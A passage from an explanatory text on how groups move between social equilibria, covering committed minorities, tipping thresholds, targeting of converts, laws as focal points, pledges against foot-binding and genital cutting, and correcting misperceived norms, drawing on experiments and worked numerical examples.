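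Galeotti and colleagues extend this to larger networks. If efforts reinforce each other and the budget is large, the planner should change each person's incentive in proportion to their eigenvector centrality, a measure that is high for people whose neighbours are well connected. In a line of three people, the middle person's incentive should change about 1.4 times as much as each of the others'. If efforts replace each other, the planner should divide people into two groups with many links between them and few within them, then encourage one group and discourage the other. In the line of three, the planner should encourage the two people at the ends and discourage the one in the middle, although the usual advice is to target central people.

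The theory assumes that players affect each other weakly enough for their efforts to settle down, which in the two-player example means that β lies between −1 and 1. This assumption guarantees that there is only one equilibrium, so the planner can shift that equilibrium but has no second one to move the group to. If the planner withdraws the added incentives, efforts return to their original levels.

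## Committed minorities and tipping points in experiments

Trials in villages and schools seldom show whether a group has moved between equilibria, because nobody knows beforehand how many equilibria the group has. In a laboratory, researchers can design a game with two equilibria, let a group settle in one, and decide how many members will always play the action from the other. These members, who keep to the new action whatever the others do, are called a committed minority and have the same role as the controlled players in a control set.

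### A new name for a face

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online for ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group saw a picture of a face. In every round the members met in random pairs, and both partners typed a name for the face at the same time. Each partner gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw only their own partner's answer and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on a single name.

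Confederates of the researchers, who looked like ordinary players, then began to enter a different name and kept to it until the end. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25 percent of the group, and on average 6 percent of the other players were using the new name in the last round. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent, and at least 72 percent of the players took up the new name. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent. In one pair of groups, the minorities differed by a single confederate, and only the larger minority succeeded.

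The confederates had no money at stake, but real campaigners would. If they had, each of six committed members in a group of 24 would at first lose about 6 cents a round on average, while everyone else would gain about 5.

### Where the 25 percent comes from

The two names were equally good, so a player who knew exactly how many people used each would switch only once half the group had. A smaller minority can succeed because players judge from a few recent partners. Centola and colleagues (2018, *Supplementary Materials*) model each player as remembering the last M names their partners used and choosing the most common one. With M at about 12, this rule predicts about 80 percent of the subjects' choices.

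Suppose 25 percent of a large group is committed and nobody else has switched. About 3 percent of the others will happen to have met mostly the new name, and they start using it. That makes it slightly more likely that the rest will meet mostly the new name too. Whether the process continues depends on the size of the minority. Let q be the new name's share of all the names in use, and let g(q) be the chance that a player's last 12 partners mostly used it, with a tie counting as half. If a share C of the group is committed, the new name's share moves towards C + (1 − C)g(q). It keeps rising as long as this is more than q, which requires

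C > (q − g(q)) / (1 − g(q)).

The hardest point to pass is where q is about 0.32. There, g(q) is about 0.10 and C must be about 0.24. In simulations with a thousand players, Centola and colleagues found the tipping point at 24.2 percent.

By the same calculation, if a match on the old name is worth a and a match on the new one is worth b, a player switches when the new name makes up at least a/(a + b) of the names they remember. This fraction is the player's threshold.

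| Names remembered | Value of a match | Threshold | Committed share needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | equal | 50% | 11% |
| 12 | equal | 50% | 24% |
| 100 | equal | 50% | 39% |
| Exact shares known | equal | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | new name worth twice as much | 33% | 10% |
| 12 | old name worth twice as much | 67% | 43% |

The published simulations agree closely with this calculation where they report a figure. In them, the necessary minority is slightly over 10 percent of the group for a memory of four, 40 percent for a memory of 100, and under 10 percent when the new name is worth twice as much as the old one. Centola and colleagues write that a bias towards the old convention requires only a marginally larger minority. That can hold for a slight bias, but by this calculation a two-to-one preference for the old convention nearly doubles the necessary share.

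The tipping point also depends on how long the planner can wait. In the model, even a small minority eventually wins by chance, though this may take an extremely long time. A minority just above the tipping point may need more than 45 rounds, the average length of the experiments. Centola and colleagues say that the 25 percent figure is not universal. Earlier estimates ranged from 10 to 40 percent.

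Andrea Baronchelli, who also worked on the 2018 experiment, published a similar naming game with Ariel Flint Ashery and Luca Maria Aiello in 2025, using language models in place of people. They used Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now several generations old, in groups of 24 or more copies that could recall only their own recent rounds. The groups settled on shared names without central direction. They also favoured some names over others, even where single copies showed no preference. Committed minorities could overturn an established name, but the share they needed depended on the model and on which name was already in use. One would expect this from the table, since a name the group favours is like one with a higher payoff.

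### When going first costs money

In the naming game, the new convention is no better than the old one. But a planner usually wants to replace a norm that does harm, and the people who abandon it first may lose a lot. *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms* (2015) describes an experiment in which players earned 100 points for keeping to the current norm and 20 for being the only one to leave it. The rules of the experiment set how many players had to leave before the norm changed.

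In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) used payoffs to determine the tipping threshold. They divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, usually of 20 people. In every period, members met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then players began to earn more from green, one by one in random order, until all of them did. Everyone knew that this would happen. But partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty, which grew with the number of people in the society who had chosen the colour that they had not.

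Let b be what a player gains by choosing green instead of blue, p the largest possible penalty, and q the share of the others who choose green. If the penalty is proportional to the share choosing the other colour, a player who chooses green can expect to lose p(1 − q)², and one who chooses blue can expect to lose pq². Green is the better choice when b is at least the difference between the two, p(1 − 2q), or in other words when

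q ≥ ½ − b/(2p).

Andreoni and colleagues call the right-hand side the tipping threshold, meaning the share that must already have moved before a player who thinks only of the current period wants to follow. Centola's 25 percent is the share that must be committed, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Some players go earlier because they hope to speed up the change. In the model, a player who expects to speed it up by γ periods acts as if the benefit were (1 + γ)b. At a tipping threshold of 43 percent, b is only 14 percent of p, so a player will go first only if they expect to speed up the change by about six periods. At a threshold of 30 percent, one and a half periods are enough. Under the distribution of γ that Andreoni and colleagues estimated from the results, about 1 percent of players would be willing to go first at the 43 percent threshold, and more than half at the 30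 percent threshold.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed, out of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Higher benefit | 30% | 6 |
| Players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Opinion poll in period 14 | 43% | 5 |
| Information about what people now prefer | 43% | 4 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 |
| Reward for the earliest movers | 43% | 3 |
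| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 |

In the baseline, no more than 20 percent of a society ever left the blue norm, even when nearly everyone would have been better off with green, according to *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, VoxEU's summary of the study. Letting players set the penalty hardly helped. Players who still preferred blue chose high penalties at the start, and players who wanted green also chose them later, to avoid the losses of a transition. Players were especially likely to raise the penalty after losing a lot from a mismatch.

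The model predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows. The test is somewhat easy, because almost any rule with a dividing line between 30 and 40 percent would do about as well. But the model also predicted well when Andreoni and colleagues fitted it to half the conditions and applied it to the others, and it gave the right outcome for all ten of Centola's groups.

The last five rows show the limits of predicting from payoffs alone. The threshold was 43 percent in all 30 of these societies, yet 16 of them changed. Andreoni and colleagues explain this by estimating how much each intervention raised γ, which describes the result but could not have predicted it.

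The poll and the information about preferences worked best, with nine successes in twelve societies (ten according to VoxEU). Neither changed anyone's payoffs. All the players already knew that preferences were shifting, but the poll showed them that the others knew too. Faster feedback did little to help and reduced the number of attempts to start a change, probably because pioneers learned sooner that they were alone.

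The reward went to the four people who had chosen the winning colour for the longest time. Every society produced a group of pioneers, but only half the societies tipped, because the reward did not encourage the slightly less willing people who had to switch next. The same problem arises in the ten offices when the three most willing adopt and nobody has a requirement of 4. Pioneers were more tolerant of risk and less inclined to conform than other players, and most of them would have earned more if everybody had stayed with blue throughout.

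### Converting the willing or the reluctant

Programmes against harmful traditions often begin with the people who are most open to change. *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions* (Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, 2020) argues that this is probably the worst way to get others to follow. Its main example is female genital cutting, where families have reason to conform so that their children can marry. The paper presents models informed by field studies.

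In the simplest model, a planner converts a share of the families, who then stop cutting regardless of what others do. Each remaining family stops if enough others have. The aim is to maximize spillover, the further change among families the planner did not convert. Efferson and colleagues prove that if everyone the planner approaches converts, targeting a random sample produces at least as much spillover as targeting the most willing families, and targeting the most resistant families produces at least as much as targeting a random sample. The willing families would have followed anyway, and converting them leaves the most resistant to social influence. The smallest control sets contain reluctant players for the same reason.

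The result changes if reluctant people often refuse. In a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities, which Efferson and colleagues cite, the participants most in favour of cutting were the least likely to respond. To see how much this can matter in the example of the ten offices, suppose the planner approaches two of them, and an office with requirement k agrees with probability 1 − k/10. The most willing office then agrees with probability 90 percent and the most reluctant with probability 10 percent. An office that agrees keeps the new system whatever happens.

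| Offices the planner approaches | Final adopters if both always agree | Average final adopters if they may refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Two at random | 6.6 on average | 2.6 |
| Requirements 8 and 9 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Requirements 5 and 6 | 10 | 4.0 |

The most reluctant pair goes from the best choice to the worst. The best pair is now in the middle, reluctant enough that they would not have joined early on their own but willing enough to have a fair chance of agreeing. Control sets are compared only by the number of players, which assumes that every player costs the same and none can refuse. That assumption suits a ministry that can give its offices orders. Reluctant players cost more if the planner pays them and refuse more often if the planner tries to persuade them.

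To find the middle pair, a planner must know everyone's requirements. A planner who doesn't know them can choose at random, which in this example beats both extremes. Efferson and colleagues also recommend a random sample, partly because people tend to associate with others who share their views. If the planner converts only willing or only resistant families, the converts may all belong to the same circles, whereas a random sample is likely to reach every circle. A mild tendency to associate with like-minded people can even help a small programme, because a new practice needs to become common only within one circle before it spreads to the next, but a strong tendency usually stops the spread.

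Whom a planner targets may matter less than the thresholds people already have. In the simulations, spillovers were large when most people were already open to change and nearly absent when most were opposed, whomever the planner approached. The target made a real difference only between these extremes. It made hardly any difference when resistant people were also likely to refuse. A larger programme still converted more people directly.

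Efferson and colleagues suggest looking at how a practice is distributed before trying to tip a group away from it. If some households follow it and their neighbors don't, social influence has probably already had its full effect, and there may be no tipping point to cross. If nearly everyone follows it, the group may be stuck in a bad equilibrium, but its members may also simply prefer the practice. They report that recent research on female genital cutting has found households that cut living alongside households that don't in some places, and little evidence of spillovers.

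### When the old choice marks a group's identity

In 1956, a council of local male leaders in the Meru district of Kenya banned female genital cutting. Many people saw the leaders as tools of the colonial power. Thousands defied the ban over the next three years, and some girls cut each other with razor blades. In the models of Efferson and colleagues, when people want to differ from another group, one group can settle into keeping the old practice. Converting some members then has little further effect.

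Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, tested this around the 2020 American presidential election. Their analysis covers 68 online groups that each began with 12 players, either all Democrats or all Republicans. The players met in random pairs and chose between two options, earning 200 points if they chose the same one and 50 if they didn't. Once a group had settled on an option, the researchers changed the payoffs of a random half of its members.

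| Points earned | Partner keeps the old option | Partner chooses the new option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old option, everyone | 200 | 50 |
| New option, players not targeted | 50 | 200 |
| New option, targeted players | 350 | 350 |

In some groups, the buttons for the two options showed the symbols @ and #. In the others, they showed partisan images, one that the players liked and one that they disliked. All the Republican groups with images settled on the one of a triumphant Trump, and all the Democratic groups with images settled on the one of a triumphant Biden, so the new option was the image they disliked. The payoffs were the same with either kind of label.

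| Chose the new option in the last period | Neutral symbols | Partisan images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted players | 94% | 66% |
| Players not targeted | 76% | 22% |

With neutral symbols, the change spread well beyond the targeted players, and the average spillover was 69 percent of the maximum. There was no spillover on average with partisan images, and the players kept choosing differently and losing points.

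There were only just enough targeted players for the switch to spread. If all six switch, each of the other six has a 6 in 11 chance of meeting someone on the new option, and switching is worthwhile when that chance is above one half. If only about four switch, as happened with the partisan images, the chance falls to about 4 in 11. The refusals among the targeted players were therefore enough to stop the spread, even if the others had not cared about the images. Each player who refused gave up at least 150 points in that period.

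Ehret and colleagues call the link between choice and identity trivial because it did not affect the payoffs. But they recruited people who felt warmly about one candidate and coldly about the other, and ran the study in the weeks around the election, so the players probably cared more about the labels than most people care about a technical standard or a form. The images also helped groups agree quickly at the start, and exploratory analyses suggest that this early agreement may have made the groups harder to move.

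Ehret and colleagues advise weakening the link between choice and identity before promoting the new choice. For example, a CNN advertisement called a face mask "not a political statement" before asking viewers to wear one. Similarly, some campaigns against female genital cutting offer alternative rites of passage, so that families can mark a daughter's coming of age without it. Ehret and colleagues know of no evidence that the advertisement worked, and of little evidence about such substitutes in general.

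## Laws, leaders and public declarations that change what people expect

Each of the ten offices keeps the old record system because it expects the others to keep it. Suppose head office announces that all ten will change to the new system on 1 March, without offering money or threatening anyone. An office that expects the other nine to change has no reason to keep the old system, since no office requires more than nine others to join it, but if it expects them to ignore the announcement, it does best to ignore it too. The announcement doesn't change any office's payoffs, so it works only if it changes what the offices expect of one another.

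### Rules that single out one equilibrium

Schelling observed that people who need to coordinate but can't talk often settle on an outcome that stands out, which he called a focal point. The legal scholar Richard McAdams, in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, argues that a law can create one. Suppose two drivers reach a crossroads at the same moment. Each wants to go first, but a crash is the worst result for both. There are two equilibria, and in each of them, one driver goes while the other waits. If a sign gives priority to one road, a driver on the other road expects cross traffic to keep moving, so waiting is the best choice even if no police are nearby.

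In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2003) had laboratory subjects play a game known as Hawk/Dove or Chicken. Messages that drew attention to one equilibrium tended to produce it, even when subjects could see that a mechanical device had picked the message at random. A message from another subject worked significantly better than the device only if that person had earned the role on merit. Since a random message carries no penalty or authority, the natural explanation is that it changed what the players expected each other to do. In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, McAdams and Nadler describe two more experiments, which held sanctions and legitimacy constant, and again argue that a law can influence people simply by making one outcome stand out.

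A planner who creates a focal point doesn't have to get anyone to switch first, because the announcement reaches all the players at once. But it can only help them choose among equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the ten offices, each office would still do better by going back, whatever it expected the others to do. A new rule also has to compete with the strong focal point that a group already has after years in the old state. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, points out that precedent makes a choice stand out, and that each repetition strengthens the precedent.

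### Officials are players too

The economist Kaushik Basu argues in *The Republic of Beliefs* that even laws with penalties work by changing what people expect. In his view, a new law is only ink on paper and doesn't change the payoffs by itself. One of his examples is the 100 km/h speed limit that Germany introduced during the 1973 oil crisis. The police could physically have stopped fast cars before the law and ignored them afterwards. If drivers slowed down, it was because they expected the police to act differently, and the police had their own reasons for doing so.

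Basu illustrates this with a game in which two citizens face a prisoner's dilemma and a third player decides whether they are fined 2 for choosing selfishly. The payoffs, with labels added, are as follows.

| What the citizens do | Official ignores violations | Official enforces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both obey | 7 each; official 0 | 7 each; official 1 |
| One obeys, one violates | 1 and 8; official 2 | 1 and 6; official 1 |
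| Both violate | 2 each; official 2 | 0 each; official 1 |

If anybody commits violations, the official does better by ignoring them, perhaps because violators pay bribes. If nobody does, the official does better by enforcing. The game therefore has two equilibria: one in which the citizens violate and the official ignores it, and one in which the citizens obey and the official is ready to enforce. Both equilibria existed before anyone wrote the law. The law can only help the three players move from one to the other.

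In this game the official alone is a direct control set. If the official starts enforcing, each citizen does better by obeying, even if the other citizen does not. Once both obey, the official wants to keep enforcing. A planner who could not control the official would have to control both citizens, because one obedient citizen does not change anyone else's best choice.

But someone has to get the official to move despite an initial loss of 1, and that person is also a player in the game. A minister who wants enforcement depends on police chiefs and voters, who also respond to one another. So it is a simplification to assume a planner who stands outside the game and can direct, pay or punish at will. The threats in Lima, for example, depended on municipal staff who were willing to carry them out. ThePrint describes the opposite case in India, where excellent laws go unenforced because citizens,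 police and magistrates all ignore violations.

### A leader everyone can see

One person whose actions everyone can see may be able to change what others expect. Acemoglu and Jackson (2015), in *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms*, model a society in which each person plays a coordination game with a member of the previous generation and another with a member of the next. People have only private, unreliable information about what the previous generation did, but occasionally there is a prominent person whose action all later generations can see.

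When few people have been cooperating, an ordinary person who cooperates will probably lose twice, first against an uncooperative predecessor and then against a successor who misreads what they did or doubts that it will last. A prominent person also loses against the predecessor, but their successor knows for certain that they cooperated, and knows that the following generation will know it too. If cooperation with the successor is valuable enough, the prominent person will cooperate without pressure or payment, so one prominent person is enough to start the change.

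The effect can fade because only the leader's own action is public. Suppose one person in ten never cooperates, and people's impressions of their predecessors are wrong one time in five. Soon after the leader, people expect 90 percent of their predecessors to have cooperated. Someone who gets a bad impression of a predecessor will still think it 69 percent likely that the predecessor cooperated, and so may still cooperate. Once people expect only two-thirds of their predecessors to have cooperated, a bad impression lowers that likelihood to 33 percent. More people then stop cooperating, which gives the generation before them less reason to cooperate.

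Acemoglu and Jackson find this kind of drift in societies that care enough about the future. It works in both directions, so low cooperation also tends to recover. In societies that look mainly to the past, history determines the norm. A planner in a forward-looking society would need new public events from time to time. In a summary for VoxEU, they suggest an amnesty for past bad behaviour, which can change expectations only if people widely understand and believe it.

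Laboratory evidence also suggests that leaders can coordinate expectations. Galeotti, Krutaj and Villeval (2026), in *The power of leadership in changing social norms in heterogeneous societies*, found that leaders the players had not chosen were highly effective at moving mixed groups to a more efficient norm. The timing of the change depended on whether leaders followed their own preferences or the majority's. Communication among the players made leaders pay more attention to the majority.

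### Laws that run ahead of habits

A strict law may change fewer people's behavior than a mild one. Acemoglu and Jackson (2017) model laws that depend partly on private individuals to report violations. People who obey the law are willing to report those they deal with who break it. If a law is so strict that most people break it, violators seldom meet anyone who will report them, so they have less reason to stop.

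A simplified example shows why the size of the step matters. A hundred workshops each want to dump a different number of loads of waste a month, from 1 to 100. Cutting back by one load costs a workshop 1. Each workshop deals with one other workshop, chosen at random. If that partner is within the legal limit, it reports any violation, and the violator pays 60. A partner over the limit keeps quiet to avoid attracting an inspector.

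Suppose the government sets a limit of 20 loads. The 20 smallest workshops comply without effort, and their compliance leads some others to comply, but the total stops at 49 workshops. Complying would cost the fiftieth workshop 30, while its expected fine is only 60 × 49/99, or 29.7. The remaining 51 keep dumping as before.

With a limit of 40 loads, all hundred workshops comply. The largest has to spend 60 to comply, but it is certain to be fined 60 if it doesn't, once the other 99 are within the limit. Suppose that after a few years the larger workshops have adapted their production and no longer want to dump more than 40 loads. The government can then lower the limit to 20. No workshop has to cut back by more than 20 loads, and everyone complies again. At each step, the workshops already within the limit act as the control set, and nobody has to recruit them. Going straight to 20 fails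 because too few workshops are within that limit at the start.

Acemoglu and Jackson's example is smoking, which governments banned first in places such as restaurants, cinemas and bars, and later in offices. They also note that people in Greece evaded 30 percent of taxes in 2011, compared with 7 percent in the UK, and link the difference partly to a lack of whistle-blowing. In Stanford News (2014), Jackson cites laws against duelling as a case where rules that conflicted strongly with a norm backfired. In the model, tightening a law abruptly can make violators behave worse, because they adjust to one another. Kenya's 1956 ban on genital cutting, which thousands defied, looks like another law that backfired. These examples illustrate the model but don't test it. People also learned more about the dangers of smoking during the decades when it was being restricted, which would have made later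 bans easier to enforce anyway.

### Switching together

Some conventions can't be changed gradually. Sweden used to drive on the left while the rest of continental Europe drove on the right, and drivers who crossed the border caused accidents by keeping to the wrong side. Mackie remarks that anyone who drove on the right to demonstrate its advantages would have been killed. When a religious party in Pakistan told the pious to drive on the right, it had to withdraw the decree within two weeks, after several serious accidents. Sweden instead had everybody switch at five o'clock one morning in 1967.

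If all the players switch on a fixed date, they avoid the losses that a control set bears while it waits for the others to switch. This works only if each player is confident that the others will switch on that date. When a country changes which side of the road it drives on, for example, drivers can be more confident of this if the government also repaints the roads.

Governments cannot order one another to switch on a given day. Many treaties therefore take effect only after enough states have joined, much like an assurance contract. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 states to ratify it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 percent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Because the United States, with 36 percent, did not ratify, Russia, with 17 percent, could decide whether the treaty took effect. It took effect in 2005,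 after Russia ratified. A threshold based on emissions can thus make a treaty depend on one large emitter.

Such a clause protects the first states to sign, but it gives them no reason to stay. Countries outside a climate treaty still benefit from its members' emissions cuts, and Canada later withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. These restrictions gave each country more reason to join as others did, which made the problem more like a stag hunt.

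### Pledges against foot-binding

For about a thousand years, many Chinese parents bound their daughters' feet. Starting when a girl was about six to eight, they bent her toes under and bandaged her feet tightly, which was extremely painful and left many women crippled. The Manchu rulers tried to abolish the custom in 1665 and again in 1847, without success, but it later disappeared within a generation. According to a survey that Mackie cites, the share bound in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, fell from 94 percent in 1899 to zero in 1919. These figures are presumably for girls reaching the age for binding, since the damage lasted for life.

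Mackie explains foot-binding as a convention of the marriage market. Parents who disliked it still bound their daughters' feet if they believed no respectable family would accept an unbound bride. In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise gave the daughters a pool of possible husbands. National societies followed in the 1890s, and one eventually had 300,000 members. These societies also campaigned to teach people about the harm of foot-binding and that the rest of the world did not practice it.

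Mackie uses one of Schelling's diagrams to show how the pledges and the campaign supported each other. Suppose a marriage market has 101 families, and n is the number of *other* families that have given up binding. A family that binds gets a payoff of n/2, because bound feet are a greater advantage when fewer girls have them. A family that doesn't bind gets n − 30.

- If everyone binds, each family gets 0. If nobody does, each gets 70.
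- A group of 31 families that stops together gets 0 each, the same as before, so it can survive as a separate circle.
- The other families want to stop only once 60 have done so.

The pledge group can therefore form long before the rest are ready to follow. Its members still need a reason to keep their word, because any one of them could get 15 instead of 0 by binding. Mackie thinks this temptation disappears once the group is large enough that its members are no worse off than before, but in the example it lasts until 60 others have stopped binding. Until then, the pledge relies on families losing honour if they break a public promise.

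Now suppose the campaign makes natural feet worth 10 more to every family and bound feet worth 10 less. The other families then want to stop binding once 20 families have stopped. The 31 pledged families are more than enough, so everyone else follows. In control-set terms, the pledged families are the first movers, and the campaign reduced the smallest sufficient control set from 60 families to 20. An observer might see no change in behaviour until the campaign had nearly succeeded, so Mackie recommends that reformers judge their progress by attitudes.

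The anthropologist Hill Gates has a different explanation, which Mackie summarises and answers. In her account, families bound more girls' feet where women's work, such as spinning and weaving at home, could be done sitting down. Factory-made goods then undercut that work, and the custom declined. The people Gates interviewed almost never recalled hearing any propaganda against footbinding, so she doubts that the anti-footbinding societies mattered outside the cities and the elite. If she is right, each family may have stopped for its own economic reasons without waiting for the others.

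Mackie replies that the two accounts are compatible. Gates also finds that families thought foot-binding necessary for a proper marriage, and that it ended quickly wherever it ended. Mackie sees signs that the societies influenced rural people indirectly, and notes that foot-binding disappeared permanently while other customs affecting women changed unevenly. The convention theory predicts a fast and permanent end. But the sudden arrival of cheap cloth could also end a custom quickly, so the speed of the change does not show that the pledges caused it.

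### Neighbours who disagree about cutting

Mackie proposed the same kind of pledge against female genital cutting in Africa, especially infibulation, in which the wound heals to leave only a small opening. His evidence that families were trapped included a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students. Sixty percent of the women thought the practice should end, but 66 percent of them planned to have their own daughters cut. In 1998, Mackie learned that villages in Senegal, starting with Malicounda, had made their own pledge without knowing about his article. Development agencies later spent millions of dollars a year on programmes that end in a public declaration.

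Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, a study that *Science* published in 2015 under another title, tested the theory behind these programmes. They begin with a simple model. Families that cut accept only cut brides, and families that don't cut accept only uncut ones. A marriage is worth b and cutting costs c, where c is smaller than b. If a share p of families cut, a family expects pb − c from cutting and (1 − p)b from not cutting. Cutting is the better choice when

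p > (b + c)/(2b).

If b is 10 and c is 2, the dividing line is 60 percent. Everyone ends up cutting if the share of families who cut is above that line, and nobody does if it is below, so a declaration by a little over 40 percent of families that they will stop should end the practice. The model also implies that almost every community should have a cutting rate near zero or near 100 percent.

Efferson and colleagues checked this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents may not answer truthfully about cutting, so the researchers looked for henna, which families there put on a girl's feet when she is cut and which leaves traces on her toenails for weeks. Photographers photographed the feet of nearly all the girls starting school, about 2,300, and doctors asked the girls whether and when they had been "purified". One community had a rate of 100 percent. The other 44 lay between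 the extremes, with no gap separating a high group from a low one.

Efferson and colleagues also tested whether neighbouring families could still belong to separate marriage pools, one that cut girls and one that didn't. They measured the attitudes of 2,260 adults by how quickly they associated cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but there was only one. In a survey, some people in every community said their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice, and others said it would not.

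Coordination may therefore matter to some families, as Efferson and colleagues stress, but they reject the idea that whole communities are trapped in an equilibrium where every family cuts. A weaker form of the convention theory is still possible. Suppose three offices out of ten would adopt the new system in any case, while the other seven need seven fellow adopters. The group can then remain at three adopters or at ten. If some families would likewise abandon cutting in any case, and their number varied between communities, cutting rates could vary smoothly even though each community had a tipping point. But this version lacks the prediction that made the theory testable, and it needs evidence of its own.

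The Sudanese data also raise doubts about who makes declarations. Vogt told the University of Zurich that declarations risk attracting only families already inclined to stop cutting, while the rest have private reasons to continue that don't depend on their neighbours. Those willing families would be like the offices with requirements 1 and 2, whose adoption doesn't lead any others to adopt. The study doesn't show that this happens, because it "did not test interventions", as Efferson told Dewedar of SciDev.Net.

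### A milder practice as a stepping stone

Reformers sometimes wonder whether to accept a less harmful practice as a first step. *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2025) models this choice for Somalia, where 98 percent of women have undergone genital cutting. In the model, each family chooses infibulation, a less invasive form called sunna, or no cutting. Each option has a value to the family apart from what others think, and families put social pressure on those that choose differently.

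Let L, M and H stand for infibulation, sunna and no cutting, and let s_LM be the pressure that families practising infibulation put on a family that chooses sunna. Sunna is a stepping stone if three conditions hold:

- u_M − s_LM ≥ u_L, so that families will leave infibulation for sunna.
- u_M − s_LM > u_H − s_LH, so that sunna is more attractive at first than no cutting.
- u_H − s_MH ≥ u_M, so that families will leave sunna for no cutting.

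In the example below, the values are 0, 3 and 5, and families practising infibulation put a pressure of 2 on sunna and 6 on no cutting.

| Payoff to a family | Infibulation | Sunna | No cutting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All others practise infibulation | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| All others practise sunna, and put a pressure of 1 on no cutting | below 0 | 3 | 4 |
| All others practise sunna, and put a pressure of 3 on no cutting | below 0 | 3 | 2 |

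Without sunna, every family would stay with infibulation. Once sunna is available, each family prefers it whatever the others do at that point, so no family has to be moved first. If the pressure on no cutting is only 1, families then abandon cutting on their own. If it is 3, they get stuck at the compromise, sunna.

Somalia seems to be in the second situation. Duarte writes in a summary of the research that sunna has largely replaced infibulation there, but that there is no robust sign of it leading to no cutting. *Changing Harmful Norms* (La Ferrara, 2025) presents two of the tests behind this conclusion. Sunna can be a stepping stone only if the pressure against going straight from infibulation to no cutting is greater than the combined pressures against the two smaller steps. The survey data suggest that it is not greater. The researchers also estimated the model and ran it forward, and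 the simulated population did not abandon cutting.

In a further simulation, the researchers moved 10 percent of families from sunna to no cutting, and everyone else eventually followed. That share is encouragingly small, but uncut girls are so rare in Somalia that there is little data on how people would behave if there were many of them.

### Telling people what others think

A group may also stay in the old state because its members misjudge one another's opinions. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied it in Saudi Arabia, where few women worked outside the home and husbands usually had the final say. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh for sessions of about 30 men from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the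 home. About three-quarters underestimated how many others in their session had agreed, even though the best guess won a prize.

The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figures. Every man could choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers called the men to ask what had happened.

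| Outcome | Not told | Told the true figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the job service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had had an interview for such a job | 1% | 6% |

The increase in sign-ups came from men who had underestimated the others' support. More wives were also working outside the home, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The later answers came from the husbands, and 24 percent of the men did not take the second survey.

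Another experiment does not rely on husbands. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. It told some of them that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This information raised the share choosing the mall from 18 to 33 percent, and the share who turned up to work there from 15 to 26 percent. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely replicates the finding that people underestimate support, but finds markedly different patterns for questions about how women's work affects the family.

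In this case no control set is necessary. A man who fears his neighbours' disapproval will change only if enough of them approve, and many men did not know that enough already did. The ten offices are different because an office still loses by changing alone, even if it learns that the others would like to change. Publishing the offices' opinions helps only if it also leads each office to expect the others to change, as the opinion poll did in the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues.

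A trial in 141 Somali communities compared the two approaches. More than 8,000 people took part in meetings where they voted anonymously on whether to abolish infibulation and guessed how the others had voted. On average, they overestimated support for the practice. In some communities, the organisers announced the result. In others, they asked people to declare publicly whether they favoured abolition by stepping into a circle. They did both in a third group of communities and neither in a fourth.

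*Changing Harmful Norms through Information and Coordination*, the paper on the trial, reports that correcting people's beliefs reduced infibulation by 39 percent two years later. According to La Ferrara, announcing the vote also raised the share of daughters who were uncut and whose families planned to leave them uncut from 3.6 to 6.8 percent. Declarations alone had no clear effect on that share, and the combination raised it by about 1.6 points.

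The effect of a declaration seems to have depended on what people expected beforehand.

| Daughters infibulated | Neither | Vote announced | Declarations | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meetings that expected more support for abolition | 4.9% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Meetings that expected less | 3.8% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 4.1% |

These percentages are based on few girls, so the differences are uncertain. But they fit the finding that more people stepped into the circle where participants had expected more support. Everyone can count these first movers. If too few people step forward at a declaration, the others may conclude that the old practice has more support than it does. A secret vote can show what the majority wants without anyone having to go first.

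## Getting a team or firm out of coordination failure

On an assembly line, the slowest worker sets the pace. If everyone is slow, a worker who speeds up alone gets tired without increasing the line's output. Economists study such teams with the minimum-effort game, also known as the weak-link game, in which everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group.

### Why large groups fall to the bottom

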